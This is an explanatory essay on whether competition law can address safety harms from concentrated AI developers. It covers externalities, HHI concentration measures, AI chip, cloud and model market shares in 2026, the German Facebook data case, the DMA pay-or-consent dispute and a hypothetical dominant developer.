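# Antitrust law and the safety harms of concentrated AI developers

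## Safety externalities, market concentration and the tools of competition law

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, forbids rivals to fix prices, restrains firms with great market power and lets governments block mergers. A few companies, the frontier developers, now train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and lawyers and economists disagree about whether antitrust could make those models safer. One difficulty is that antitrust mainly protects buyers, and many of the people an AI system could hurt are not buyers.

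### Costs that fall on outsiders

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on someone outside the transaction that caused it. Suppose a developer sells access to a coding model, and a subscriber uses it to find a flaw in a hospital's software, break in, and lock the patient records until the hospital pays a ransom. The hospital and the patients whose operations it postpones bear the cost, though they had no part in the sale. That cost is a safety externality, meaning a cost of an AI system's failure or misuse that neither the seller nor the buyer takes into account.

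Suppose a safeguard would cost the developer $10 million a year and prevent $50 million of expected damage to hospitals and other outsiders, but only $2 million of that damage would come back to the developer through lawsuits and lost customers. Society would gain a net $40 million from the safeguard, but the developer would lose $8 million, so a developer that considers only its own finances would not build it. If the victims could sue and recover everything, the developer would face the full $50 million and have a financial reason to build the safeguard. Liability law, taxes and safety regulation are the usual ways to close this gap between the developer's incentives and society's interests.

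Poor quality is a different problem because it harms the customer. An accounting firm that pays for a model which adds up columns wrongly can complain, refuse to renew or switch to a rival, and a seller that expects this has a reason to fix the fault. If the seller has no serious rivals and lets the product get worse, antitrust lawyers recognise the result as harm to consumers. The hospital was never a customer, so it cannot put the same pressure on the seller. The subscriber who attacked it might even pay extra for a model without the safeguard.

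One defect can cause both a quality problem and an externality. If a model writes insecure code, the software company that bought the model has to make repairs, which is a quality problem. That company's users may also have their data stolen. This harm is largely an externality, although the developer bears some of it if the software company switches to a competitor as a result. The two categories therefore overlap, but evidence that competition makes models more reliable for paying customers still does not show that it protects third parties.

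### What the law prohibits

*Agreements between competitors.* Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition. Under both laws, an unwritten understanding between rivals counts as an agreement. Article 101 exempts an agreement if it improves production or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves real competition in place.

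*Monopolization and abuse.* Section 2 of the Sherman Act bans monopolization, which means winning or keeping monopoly power by shutting out rivals. Being large and charging high prices are lawful. Article 102 of the EU treaty bans the abuse of dominance, meaning market power that lets a firm act largely independently of its rivals and customers. The EU's Court of Justice held in *AKZO* (1991) that a 50% market share is evidence of dominance except in exceptional circumstances. An exclusionary abuse weakens or shuts out rivals, much as in American law. An exploitative abuse imposes unfair prices or terms on the firm's trading partners, and section 2 has no equivalent. Germany's competition authority relied on the idea of exploitative abuse, under German law, when it ruled against Facebook's data collection in 2019.

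*Merger control.* Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition" (quoted in Fisher, *Progression and Retrogression in Antitrust Scrutiny under the Merger Guidelines*). The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce it. The FTC used to be more independent of the president than the Justice Department, but a Supreme Court decision left it just as beholden to the White House, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. The European Commission reviews large mergers in Europe and was due to finish rewriting its guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*. Unlike the other tools, merger control usually operates before any harm has happened.

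*Remedies.* Authorities can seek fines, orders to change conduct, or a break-up, as with Standard Oil in 1911. People who lose money through a violation can sue for damages, and in the United States they can recover three times their loss. However, American courts award damages only for the kind of injury that antitrust exists to prevent, such as an overcharge, so the hospital in the example would have trouble bringing a claim.

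These remedies are slow. Kollnig and Li (2023), in *Exploring Antitrust and Platform Power in Generative AI*, point to two European Commission cases against Google, with fines of €4.125 billion and €2.42 billion. Each case took years to build, and the court stage then took about four more years. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, conclude that fines alone are too little and long cases come too late to restore competition once a market has closed. In merger cases, American officials currently favour divestitures, where the merging firms sell part of the business. Justus, Dunlop and colleagues (2026), in *Merger Control 2026*, report that the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief praised divestitures for sparing officials and courts "costly monitorship". In AI safety, few people would consider ongoing monitoring a drawback, because a model's behaviour can change with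 every update.

### How courts judge conduct

American courts sort agreements between competitors into two groups. Those in the first group are illegal per se, whatever reason the parties give. Price fixing is the standard example, and the group also includes agreements to divide up customers and many output restrictions, which are agreements to make, develop or sell less. The plaintiff has to prove the agreement but not that it did any damage.

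Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition. The plaintiff first shows a substantial harm to competition. The defendant then offers a justification, for instance that the agreement made a new product possible. If that succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the parties could have got the same benefit with a less restrictive arrangement. Because the test considers only effects on competition, a hospital's safety from attack does not naturally count as either a harm or a benefit, and much of the argument over safety agreements is about whether it can be counted.

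Both tests rest on the consumer welfare standard, under which courts should judge conduct by its effect on buyers through price, output, quality and innovation. Kollnig and Li trace the standard's influence to the Chicago School of economics and to books that Robert Bork and Richard Posner published in the 1970s. The standard can easily cover poor AI quality, but it leaves out the safety externality almost by definition, because the victim is not a buyer. Critics of the standard want antitrust law to address market structure and private power for their own sake. That would widen its scope, but addressing private power is still not the same as addressing harm to third parties such as hospitals.

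### Measuring concentration

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. In a market where four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. The index is 10,000 for a monopoly and 100 for a market split equally among a hundred firms. Squaring gives large firms disproportionate weight, so the leader in the four-firm example contributes over half of the index with 40% of the sales.

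The U.S. Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission's *Merger Guidelines* (2023) treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and the market in the example is far above that threshold. The agencies presume a merger illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. The rise equals twice the product of the merging firms' percentage shares. If the firms with 20% and 10% merged, the index would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400, to 3,400, and the agencies would presume the merger illegal. The companies could then try to rebut the presumption.

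The threshold was also 1,800 from 1982 to 2010, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. In 2010 the agencies raised it to 2,500 and required the merger to add more than 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). *Meet the New FTC—Same as the Old FTC*, an article in the magazine Reason, attacks the 2023 guidelines for dropping the consumer welfare standard in favour of market shares. The FTC under the Trump administration announced in February 2025 that those guidelines remained in effect. In January 2026 an agency lawyer said that staff were using them on AI deals (Brown, 2026, *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*). The guidelines do not bind judges, and the Congressional Research Service doubts that courts, which have mostly asked about economic welfare, will give market structure independent weight.

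A high index affects how the agencies treat a merger, but it is not itself an offence. A company that reaches a 60% market share by building a better product has broken no law. The index also depends on how the market is defined, and in AI different definitions can give completely different results.

### How concentrated AI is in late 2026

Stucke and Ezrachi describe AI as a supply chain that runs from chips and cloud computing, through the developers who train models, to the applications that reach users.

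Chips are the most concentrated layer. Nvidia supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (November 2026). The research group Epoch AI also puts Nvidia's share above 60%, with Google and Amazon making up much of the rest. A 60% share alone adds 3,600 to the index, twice the American threshold. Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), a Chinese business article whose title means roughly "Nvidia's moat under siege", gives Nvidia a much higher share, about 90% of AI accelerators, but doesn't explain its method. The figures most likely differ because Epoch AI includes the chips Google and Amazon design for their own data centers, which a count of chips on open sale would leave out.

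The choice of geographic market matters as much. In China, Nvidia had 34% of the market for data-center AI accelerators in the first half of 2026 and Huawei had 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Those two shares alone bring the index to 1,940, so the Chinese market is also highly concentrated by the US standard. However, no firm comes near the 50% share that suggests dominance in Europe.

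Prices and profit margins can indicate market power without requiring a definition of the market. Huxiu reports that Nvidia's high-end chips sell for about 30,000 dollars each and that its profit margin is around 75%, some 20 percentage points above its closest competitor's. Margins that high suggest market power, though they may partly reflect scarcity, since Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) notes that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Google is the rival gaining ground. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You estimates that the computing power shipped in Google's own chips, called TPUs, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh reports in *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (2026) that OpenAI said in October it planned to buy TPUs, and that Anthropic's stock-market filing tied roughly 400 billion dollars of its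 computing commitments to them.

Cloud computing looks less concentrated. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Synergy Research Group's figures for the third quarter of 2026: Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, Oracle and Alibaba 4% each, and everyone else 3% or less. The squares of these shares add up to a little over 1,350, well under 1,800. But Synergy's market covers all cloud infrastructure, including ordinary storage and web hosting. For AI chips, Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The index depends on how the 71% is divided among the five. Equal shares would contribute about 1,000, and if one company held most of the 71%, the figure would be several times that.

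For frontier models, more than for any other layer, how concentrated the market looks depends on the choice of measure. Korinek and Vipra (2024) write in *Concentrating Intelligence* that when they circulated a first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a significant technical lead and OpenAI had most of the market. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users compare two answers and pick the better one. OpenAI's best model was 37 points ahead of Google's, which means users would prefer it about 55% of the time. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra compared this to Bertrand competition, the textbook case in which sellers of near-identical products undercut each other until the price falls to cost. Yet OpenAI still had a large lead in users and revenue.

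Many developers can have comparably capable models while a few make most of the sales. Free models complicate measurement further, because a developer like Meta, which gave its Llama models away, could have many users and almost no share of revenue. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, but a concentration index can't be calculated from a capability ranking. The index would be 625 with sixteen equal rivals, and 3,333 if buyers regard only three developers as real alternatives and those three split the market evenly. Economists disagree about whether the rivalry of 2024 can last, given the cost of training each new model.

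Applications do not form a single market. A lawyer who needs a research tool will not accept a drawing program instead, so each kind of application would need its own concentration index. The larger companies do, however, control the routes to users. Stucke and Ezrachi list Google in search, Google and Apple in phone operating systems, Amazon in online shopping and Meta in social networks, as of 2024. Such a company can offer an AI feature to its existing users without having to attract them individually.

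Measuring market share one layer at a time also misses how some firms span several layers. Google designs chips, rents out computing, trains the Gemini models and owns the search engine and phone software through which people use them. Model developers have also moved into cloud infrastructure. Anthropic, with 2% of that market, and SpaceX, which bought the model developer xAI in 2026 and has 3%, have both entered Synergy's top ten. OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on the big cloud companies for computing power, according to Epoch AI, and some of those companies sell competing models. Chicago School theorists worried little about such vertical integration because they reasoned that the firm still faces rivals at every layer. That reasoning is weakest where one of the layers is as concentrated as chips.

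### Four views

People who accept most of these facts still disagree about how antitrust should respond. Some would treat unsafe conduct by a dominant developer as an abuse in itself, following the German decision against Facebook. Others think concentration itself is the danger and would use merger control and break-ups to reduce it. A third group blames a race in which each developer cuts safety work for fear that rivals will get ahead. They would let competitors cooperate on safety, perhaps under an antitrust safe harbor that shields defined conduct from liability. The rest think antitrust is the wrong tool for harms to outsiders and that legislators should leave safety to regulation.

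## The Facebook case: data collection as an abuse of dominance

In February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Facebook to stop combining users' data from different sources without their consent. It treated Facebook's terms as an exploitative abuse of dominance and used privacy law to judge them unfair. The decision suggests that a dominant firm can break competition law by causing harm other than high prices.

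The case went through three courts and ended in a settlement in October 2024, more than eight years after the office opened it. No court gave a final judgment on whether the order was lawful. The order protected Facebook's own users, who had a contract with the company, so they were in a different position from the hospital in the earlier example.

### The 2019 order

To join Facebook, people had to accept terms that let the company collect data about them outside the social network. Some of the data came from other services that Facebook owned, including Instagram, WhatsApp and the virtual-reality business Oculus. The rest came from unrelated websites and apps that had installed Facebook's "Business Tools", such as the Like button, the Facebook login and the Facebook Pixel tracking code. If someone read about depression on a health website with a Like button, Facebook could record the visit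 and link it to their account, even if they never clicked the button.

The order covered only this outside data, not the data people generate by using Facebook itself. In its summary of the decision, *Facebook, Exploitative business terms pursuant to Section 19(1) GWB* (2019), the Bundeskartellamt accepted that a network funded by advertising has to process a good deal of personal data.

The office first had to show that Facebook was dominant, which meant defining a market. It chose social networks for private users in Germany, because people used Facebook mostly to connect with others in their own country. A recent addition to German law allowed a free service like Facebook to count as a market. The office then asked which other services could replace Facebook for its users. It excluded LinkedIn and Xing, because they serve professional contacts, as well as WhatsApp, YouTube, Snapchat, Twitter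 and Instagram. Google+ was closing, so Facebook's only competitors were a few small German networks.

In this market Facebook had more than 95% of daily users, more than 80% of monthly users and more than 50% of registered users. The office relied mainly on the daily figure because, in its view, a social network's success depends on how intensively people use it. The market excluded YouTube and Instagram, but the office calculated that even if it added YouTube, Snapchat, Twitter, WhatsApp and Instagram, the Facebook group's share would be far above the 40% at which German law presumes dominance. This mostly answers the objection that the office defined the market to make Facebook look dominant, although the group's share was higher in that calculation because Facebook owned two of the five added services.

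Facebook's dominance also depended on how hard it was for users to leave. A person who moves to another network loses touch with everyone who stays behind, which discourages users from switching. StudiVZ and SchülerVZ led the German market before Facebook arrived, but their operator went insolvent in 2017. Another network, Lokalisten, closed in 2016. The office concluded that the market was tipping towards a monopoly.

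It then took its standard for deciding whether Facebook's terms were unfair from earlier rulings of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. In the *VBL-Gegenwert* cases, that court had held that a dominant firm can abuse its position by using contract terms that violate the civil code, in particular if its use of them is a manifestation of market power. In *Pechstein*, it had held that when one side can practically dictate a contract, judges must weigh the constitutional rights of both sides. The office reasoned that the same approach should apply to data protection law, because that law also exists to correct an imbalance of power, between organisations and individuals. It therefore measured Facebook's terms against the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

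The GDPR lets a company process personal data only on certain grounds. Facebook claimed it needed the data to provide its service. The office replied that this would justify unlimited collection, since a company could make any data "necessary" by designing its business around them. Facebook also claimed a legitimate interest in the data, but the office gave more weight to the interests of users, who had no way to prevent the collection. The remaining ground was consent, which the office considered invalid because users would lose access to Facebook if they refused. It therefore concluded that the terms breached the GDPR.

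The office still had to connect the breach with Facebook's dominance. It did not try to prove that a smaller company could never have used the same terms, arguing that a looser connection was enough. Facebook's market power helped make the terms unlawful, because the balance of power is relevant to whether consent is valid under the GDPR. The terms also reinforced that power, because the extra data gave Facebook an advantage over competitors and made it harder for new ones to enter the market.

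The order gave Facebook twelve months to change its terms so that people could refuse to have their data combined and still use the network. It imposed no fine. Andreas Mundt, the office's president, called the remedy an "internal divestiture of Facebook's data", as PYMNTS reported. The comparison with a break-up overstates the remedy, since Facebook could still combine the data of everyone who agreed.

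### The Düsseldorf court's objections

Facebook appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf and asked it to suspend the order during the appeal. The court agreed on 26 August 2019. Colangelo (2019), in *Facebook and the Bundeskartellamt's Winter of Discontent*, reports that the judges thought little of the office's reasoning and called parts of it "meaningless".

The Düsseldorf judges objected mainly that they could see no damage to competition. *OLG Düsseldorf expresses serious doubt over legality of Bundeskartellamt's Facebook decision* (Etteldorf, 2019) explains that even if Facebook had broken the GDPR, a breach of privacy law does not by itself show anti-competitive conduct. The judges also pointed out that a user who gives data to Facebook can give the same data to a competitor, whereas a customer who overpays has less money to spend elsewhere.

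The court also wanted proof that dominance had caused the harm. CMS's *EU Competition Law Briefing* (2020), a law firm's presentation on the case, sums up the judges' question as whether users accepted the terms because of Facebook's dominance or out of laziness. If people also accept unread terms on websites with plenty of competitors, dominance does not explain why they accepted Facebook's.

The judges also did not accept that Facebook had forced anyone to sign up. Facebook had 32 million monthly users in a country of about 83 million people, so most of the population did not use it in a given month. This is weaker evidence of free choice than it looks, because many non-users were children or had no interest in social networks. It does not show what options were open to someone who wanted a social network but disliked the tracking.

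The office had also argued that the extra data hurt Facebook's competitors. Its order allowed Facebook to combine data if users consented, but the court reasoned that if the combined data shut out competitors, it would do so with or without consent. The court held that the remedy could not cure this harm and was unlawful for that reason alone (translated in CRonline's *Düsseldorf Court of Appeal Revokes Antitrust Authority's Data Processing Prohibition for Facebook*). The court was right that consent is an odd remedy for an injury to competitors, but it overstated the point, because if many users refused, Facebook would have less data and a smaller advantage.

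### The Federal Court of Justice's answer

On 23 June 2020 the Federal Court of Justice overturned the suspension. Podszun (2020), in *Facebook @ BGH*, wrote that his team had estimated the cartel office's chances beforehand and that he would not have bet on the office winning.

The court upheld the order for the time being, but on different reasoning. It objected that users could not choose between a version of Facebook that drew on their activity elsewhere on the internet to personalise the service more heavily and one that used only what they disclosed on Facebook itself. People who wanted the social network had to accept the tracking. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the court did not consider compliance with the GDPR decisive.

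This addressed most of the Düsseldorf judges' concerns. The court put weight on how hard it was to switch, since a person whose friends are all on Facebook gains little from the freedom to stay away. The cartel office had also found that a substantial share of users wanted to disclose less. The court reasoned that if competition had been working, some network would have offered them that option. No network did because Facebook was dominant, and the lack of such an offer was a harm to competition regardless of why individual users accepted the terms.

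The court also thought the terms could hinder Facebook's competitors, because more data would strengthen its hold on users and help it earn more from advertising. It therefore treated the same conduct as both exploitative and exclusionary. Lawyers usually separate the two, but combining them fits a business in which users supply the data that attract advertisers.

The court's new theory is harder to apply to other cases. The cartel office's theory requires an unlawful contract term and some link between that term and market power. The court's theory also requires evidence that customers want a different product and that competition would supply it. The ruling was also provisional. The court had to decide only whether there were serious doubts about the order, and Facebook's main appeal was still pending in Düsseldorf.

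### The EU Court of Justice's ruling

In March 2021 the Düsseldorf judges paused that appeal and sent questions to the EU's Court of Justice, including whether a competition authority may interpret the GDPR, given that the regulation has its own enforcers. The Court answered on 4 July 2023 in case C-252/21. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023) reproduces the operative part.

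The Court held that a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR if it needs to do so to establish an abuse of dominance, provided that it cooperates with the data protection authorities. If a data protection authority has already ruled on the same or similar terms, the competition authority must follow that ruling. It must consult the data protection authorities if the scope of such a ruling is unclear, if they are investigating the terms, or if none of them has examined the terms yet. It may continue if they do not object or do not reply within a reasonable time.

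Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the body responsible for Meta (the name of Facebook's parent company since 2021). The cartel office had briefed the Irish commission during its investigation and stayed in regular contact with data protection authorities, none of which claimed exclusive competence. Germany's data protection authorities had jointly stated that privacy enforcement should not be the only response to privacy violations. Cooperation would be harder if competition and data protection authorities disagreed about what the law required.

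The Court held that people can validly consent to data processing by a dominant company, but that dominance is an important factor in deciding whether they consented freely. The company has to prove that they did. In a phrase that would soon matter to Meta, the Court added that people who refuse should be able to get an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

The Court left Meta little room to avoid asking for consent. A company can justify using outside data as necessary to perform its contract with users only if the data are objectively indispensable to the contract's main purpose. Stricter rules apply when a website's subject reveals something sensitive about a visitor, such as their health or religion. The GDPR prohibits Meta from linking a visit to such a site with a user's account unless an exception applies, and merely visiting the site does not count as making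 the information public.

Commentators differ on how much the ruling settled. *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), an article in *European Papers*, considers the Court's reading of the GDPR less innovative than the rest of the judgment, though helpful as a restatement of existing law. Alba Ribera Martínez argues on a Wolters Kluwer competition law blog that the Court avoided the main point of contention, how far antitrust authorities can go in using the GDPR.

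### The 2024 settlement

Meta and the Bundeskartellamt negotiated during the litigation. The office closed the case on 10 October 2024, and Meta withdrew its appeal, which made the 2019 order final. The office's *Facebook proceeding concluded* (2024) lists the changes Meta had made or promised.

The largest change was the Accounts Centre, a settings page that Meta introduced in 2023. It lets people choose whether to connect Facebook and Instagram, and they can keep the two separate without a significant loss of quality. A different setting controls whether Meta may add data from outside websites and apps. People who refuse can make an exception for the Facebook login, which previously worked only for those who accepted everything. Meta also agreed to show users who had already consented a prominent notice with links to the new options. Whatever users choose, Meta can still combine their data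 for a limited time for security.

The Bundeskartellamt did not claim that this had removed all its concerns. *Proceedings against Meta/Facebook*, its history of the case, calls the choice offered by the Accounts Centre "largely free and informed" and says the details could be improved. The office closed the case at its own discretion, partly because other authorities now had the power to demand more, and did not determine whether Meta complied with the other laws.

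### Does any breach of law become an abuse?

Supporters of the 2019 order point out that Facebook charges its users nothing. They argue that a monopolist that sells bread can exploit its customers by raising the price, whereas a free social network exploits them by taking more data or offering worse privacy. On this view, excessive data collection is equivalent to an overcharge, and an authority that looks only at prices will miss it. It is hard to decide how much data is too much, but the GDPR offers an answer that legislators have already debated, so an authority that relies on it does not have to invent a fair "price" in data. Giovanni Buttarelli, then the EU's data protection supervisor, welcomed the order and warned other companies that rely on tracking to take notice. The consumer federation vzbv, which took part in the case, argues in *Meta may only combine personal data from Facebook,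 Instagram and Co* (2024) that companies must not use market power to collect unlimited data.

Opponents object that if breaking the law were enough for an abuse, the competition authority could punish a dominant company for breaking any of the thousands of laws it has to obey. A dominant supermarket chain that broke fire regulations or underpaid its staff could be fined up to 10% of turnover, while small companies that did the same would face only the ordinary penalties. A Mondaq note on the Düsseldorf ruling states that not every breach of law is also a breach of competition law. In practice, two authorities might also read the same rule differently, and a company that had satisfied its data protection regulator could still lose an antitrust case.

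The cartel office's reasoning contains a partial answer. The office relied on laws that protect the weaker side of an unequal bargain, which would exclude fire regulations, and it required a link with market power. But the first limit would still admit many rules, since consumer law, tenancy law and much of employment law also protect a weaker party. It would also exclude most safety law, which mainly protects people outside the contract.

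The courts narrowed the theory further. The Federal Court of Justice hardly relied on the GDPR. The EU Court accepted that compliance with it could be "a vital clue" to whether a company was competing by normal methods, but did not treat a breach as sufficient proof. The objection therefore has much more force against the original order than against the law as it stood after 2023. It still has some force because, as Ribera Martínez noted, the EU Court did not say where the limits are.

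### Did dominance cause the harm?

The argument about causation is harder to resolve because the two German courts asked different questions. The Düsseldorf judges asked why individual users had accepted the terms, while the Federal Court of Justice asked what kinds of service would have been available if Facebook had faced competition.

Suppose that 70 of every 100 users never read the terms and would have clicked "accept" on any network. The other 30 dislike the tracking but accept it because their friends are on Facebook. An investigator who looks at the typical user will find that dominance made no difference to that user's choice. But 30% of users might be enough to support a rival with better privacy, if their friends could move with them. Dominance can therefore keep a product off the market even when most users would have accepted the terms anyway.

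The Federal Court's question seems better suited to a case about lock-in. People rarely read contracts, so a strict test of individual motives would make exploitation almost impossible to prove. It would also reward companies for writing terms too long for anyone to read.

But the Federal Court's answer depends on a prediction that competitors would have offered users a service that collected less data. Many websites and apps with plenty of competitors also track their users heavily, which suggests that competition for advertising money can encourage tracking. Some economic models of data collection support this, particularly where one person's data reveal something about others. The cartel office had evidence that many users wanted to disclose less, but people who say in a survey that they value privacy may not give up much for it. It would also take evidence about costs and advertising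 revenue to show that a competitor would have profited from serving these users.

A fair test of what people want would be to offer them an equally good version of Facebook with less tracking and count how many choose it. Meta offered nothing close to that in 2019, and consumer groups argue that the versions it has offered since are still too slanted to reveal people's preferences.

### What the case achieved

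People can now use Facebook and refuse to let Meta combine their Facebook data with data from Instagram or outside websites, which they could not do in 2019. This is a gain for people who want to keep that data separate. The authority that secured it had to argue for a new legal theory against a company with ample money for lawyers.

It also came late. The cartel office took almost three years to reach its decision, and another five years and eight months passed before it closed the case. The courts caused only part of that delay. vzbv points out that the office could have enforced the order immediately after the Federal Court's ruling of June 2020, but it negotiated instead, and Meta introduced the Accounts Centre three years later. The negotiations may have produced better controls than a fight over enforcement would have, but Meta went on using the data in the meantime and paid no fine.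 The office's closing statement includes no figure for how many people have used the new settings, so it is hard to tell how much the settings have reduced the data Meta combines.

It is also unclear how much of the change the order caused. By the time the office closed the case, the EU Court had interpreted the GDPR strictly, and the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) had applied to Meta for seven months. The DMA regulates the largest online platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Its Article 5(2) forbids them from combining people's data across services without valid consent, so Meta would have had to give European users some choice even without the German case.

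However, the German case probably helped bring about that rule. The cartel office states that Article 5(2) draws on the issues in its Facebook decision, and *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026), a report by the European consumer organisation BEUC, also describes the DMA as building on the decision. Germany also changed its own law in 2021 to give the office broader powers over companies of "paramount significance" across markets, and the office put Meta in that category in May 2022. The office also used the new provision in a case about Meta's virtual-reality headsets, which people could use only with a Facebook account, and Meta dropped the requirement. The case's most lasting effect may therefore be that legislators turned a contested theory of abuse into plain prohibitions, which lends some support to those who prefer regulation to antitrust.

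### Pay or consent

Once the European Commission has designated a company as a gatekeeper for particular services under the DMA, it does not have to define a market, prove dominance or show that dominance caused a harm. Those questions took up much of the German case.

In November 2023, shortly before the DMA's obligations took effect, Meta let Facebook and Instagram users in the EU choose between consenting to full use of their data for personalised advertising and paying a monthly subscription for a version without ads. Meta could cite the EU Court's remark about an appropriate fee. But people unwilling to pay had much the same choice as in 2019, which was to accept the data collection or leave.

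On 23 April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million (European Commission, *Commission finds Apple and Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*, 2025). It found that Meta should have offered an equivalent service that used less personal data. The fine covers only the period from March 2024, when the obligations began to apply, to November 2024, when Meta added a free option with less personalised ads (European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*). The decision came thirteen months after the Commission opened the proceedings (Wolters Kluwer, *The DMA's Teeth*), well under half the time the cartel office took to reach its order.

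Meta has challenged the fine before the EU's General Court. According to MLex's *Meta contests EU fine for breaching DMA at court* (2025), Meta argues that the Commission misjudged the subscription option, misinterpreted an earlier EU judgment, ignored the views of data protection authorities and refused Meta access to information. Barczentewicz, in *How will the EU DMA "pay or consent" decision impact Meta's business?*, criticises the Commission for saying it is willing to disregard the economic harm that enforcement causes gatekeepers. A court in an abuse case would find it harder to disregard such harm. The cartel office, for example, weighed the efficiencies of Facebook's business model against users' interests before it found the terms abusive.

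The dispute over what Meta has to offer continued after the fine. The Commission maintained that Meta might still be breaking the law after November 2024, and in December 2025 Meta promised to introduce another version of its offer. According to the European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025), users would get an effective choice between sharing all their data for fully personalised ads and sharing less for more limited personalisation. Meta introduced the new version in January 2026, and the Commission said it would then collect evidence on how many people chose each option.

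BEUC examined the new version in March 2026 and concluded that most of the problems remained. The first screen still asks people to choose between paying and seeing ads, and the option with less tracking appears only later. Meta keeps each person's previous setting as the default, but many people probably never reached the relevant screen in the earlier version because a message had already told them they were "all set". People who choose less tracking also have to sit through ad breaks, and BEUC argues that having less data doesn't make these breaks necessary. BEUC has campaigned against the model since 2023 and is hardly neutral, but the defaults and ad breaks would distort any count of how many people prefer to be tracked. BEUC asked the Commission to impose periodic penalty payments until Meta complies.

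Meta's description of its ad-supported service as "free of charge" is also in dispute. In September 2025 the Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court whether a company misleads consumers when it advertises a service as free while exploiting their data.

In June 2026, EU judges ruled on Meta's status under the DMA, but not on the fine. They upheld the designation of Messenger but found that the Commission had failed to justify designating Marketplace, Facebook's buying and selling service. Euronews (2026) reported that the Commission can designate Marketplace again if its user numbers recover.

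## View one: unsafe conduct by a dominant AI developer is an abuse

People who hold the first view would apply the method of the Facebook case to AI safety, with the EU's AI Act in place of the GDPR. Under that act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must test the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from intruders. Supporters of this view argue that a dominant developer that neglects these duties gives customers a worse deal than they would accept if they had a real choice.

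### Why the reasoning might carry over

A customer who pays the same price for a less safe model is worse off, just as if the price had risen. The AI Act could define how much safety is enough, as the GDPR did for privacy. A dominant developer that ignores its legal duties also saves time and money, which it can use to take business from rivals that obey the law.

Peter van de Waerdt argues in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* that abuse cases depend on whether a company stepped outside "competition on the merits", and that a company clearly does so when it breaks EU law to get more of an essential resource. He sees a precedent in *AstraZeneca* (2012), where the EU Court of Justice held that a drug company had abused its dominance by misleading patent offices to get longer protection than it was entitled to. That case involved patent law and Facebook's involved data protection law, but the same argument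 could apply to breaches of safety law.

The Court's conditions for using the GDPR could also apply to the AI Act. A competition authority must consult the data protection authorities because the EU treaties impose a general duty of cooperation, so it would presumably also have to consult whoever enforces the AI Act, which for general-purpose models is the European Commission. A national authority would therefore find it hard to build a case on a reading of the act that the Commission rejects.

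However, a breach of the AI Act would not be enough to win the case under EU law, any more than a GDPR breach is. *Another Missed Opportunity?* (Brook and Eben, 2023) explains that German case law on unfair terms is looser, since it did not require the cartel office to weigh the effects on competition separately. The EU Court allowed privacy law to be considered because access to personal data had become a "significant parameter of competition". An authority would need to show something similar about safety. That is plausible if a model tends to write insecure code, which buyers care about, but much less plausible if the concern is that it would help someone attack a hospital.

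### An invented developer

Imagine a developer called Alder that sells an assistant to the public and a model to software companies. Alder does four things that worry the cartel office:

- It trains on its customers' conversations and gives them no way to refuse.
- Its coding agent comes with permission to read every file and run any command, unless the customer finds the setting and changes it.
- Its contracts make customers pay for all damage the model causes, including damage from faults Alder knew about.
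- It released its newest model without testing whether the model could help with cyberattacks.

The office first has to prove dominance. Suppose Alder takes 55% of European revenue from general-purpose models sold to businesses. That is above both the 50% share that suggests dominance in EU law and Germany's 40% threshold. Alder would reply that this market is too narrow because customers can run free models on their own computers, and that many customers already use several developers and can switch with modest changes to their software. This is a serious reply, because a company that leaves Alder mainly loses the time it takes to adapt and retest its products, whereas people who left Facebook lost touch with friends. Dominance is easier to show when the model is part of a product that customers can't easily replace, like a search engine or an office suite.

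A large number of users would not prove that a developer is dominant. In August 2026 the EU classed ChatGPT as a "very large search engine" because it has well over 45 million monthly users there, according to n-tv's *EU überwacht ChatGPT künftig nach "strengsten Vorschriften"* (2026). That classification is based on the number of users, many of whom may also use a competing assistant.

The theory runs into more trouble if Alder has two rivals of its own size, because with 30% each, none of the three reaches 40%. The German competition act, as reproduced in TU Dresden's *Gesetz gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen*, presumes that up to three companies are dominant together if they hold half the market, or up to five if they hold two thirds. But under a clause in Edificia's *Gesetz gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen*, the companies can rebut this by showing that market conditions make substantial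 competition between them likely. Price cuts and a new model every few months would be good evidence of that. So a race in which developers cut safety work would also help them show that they are not dominant.

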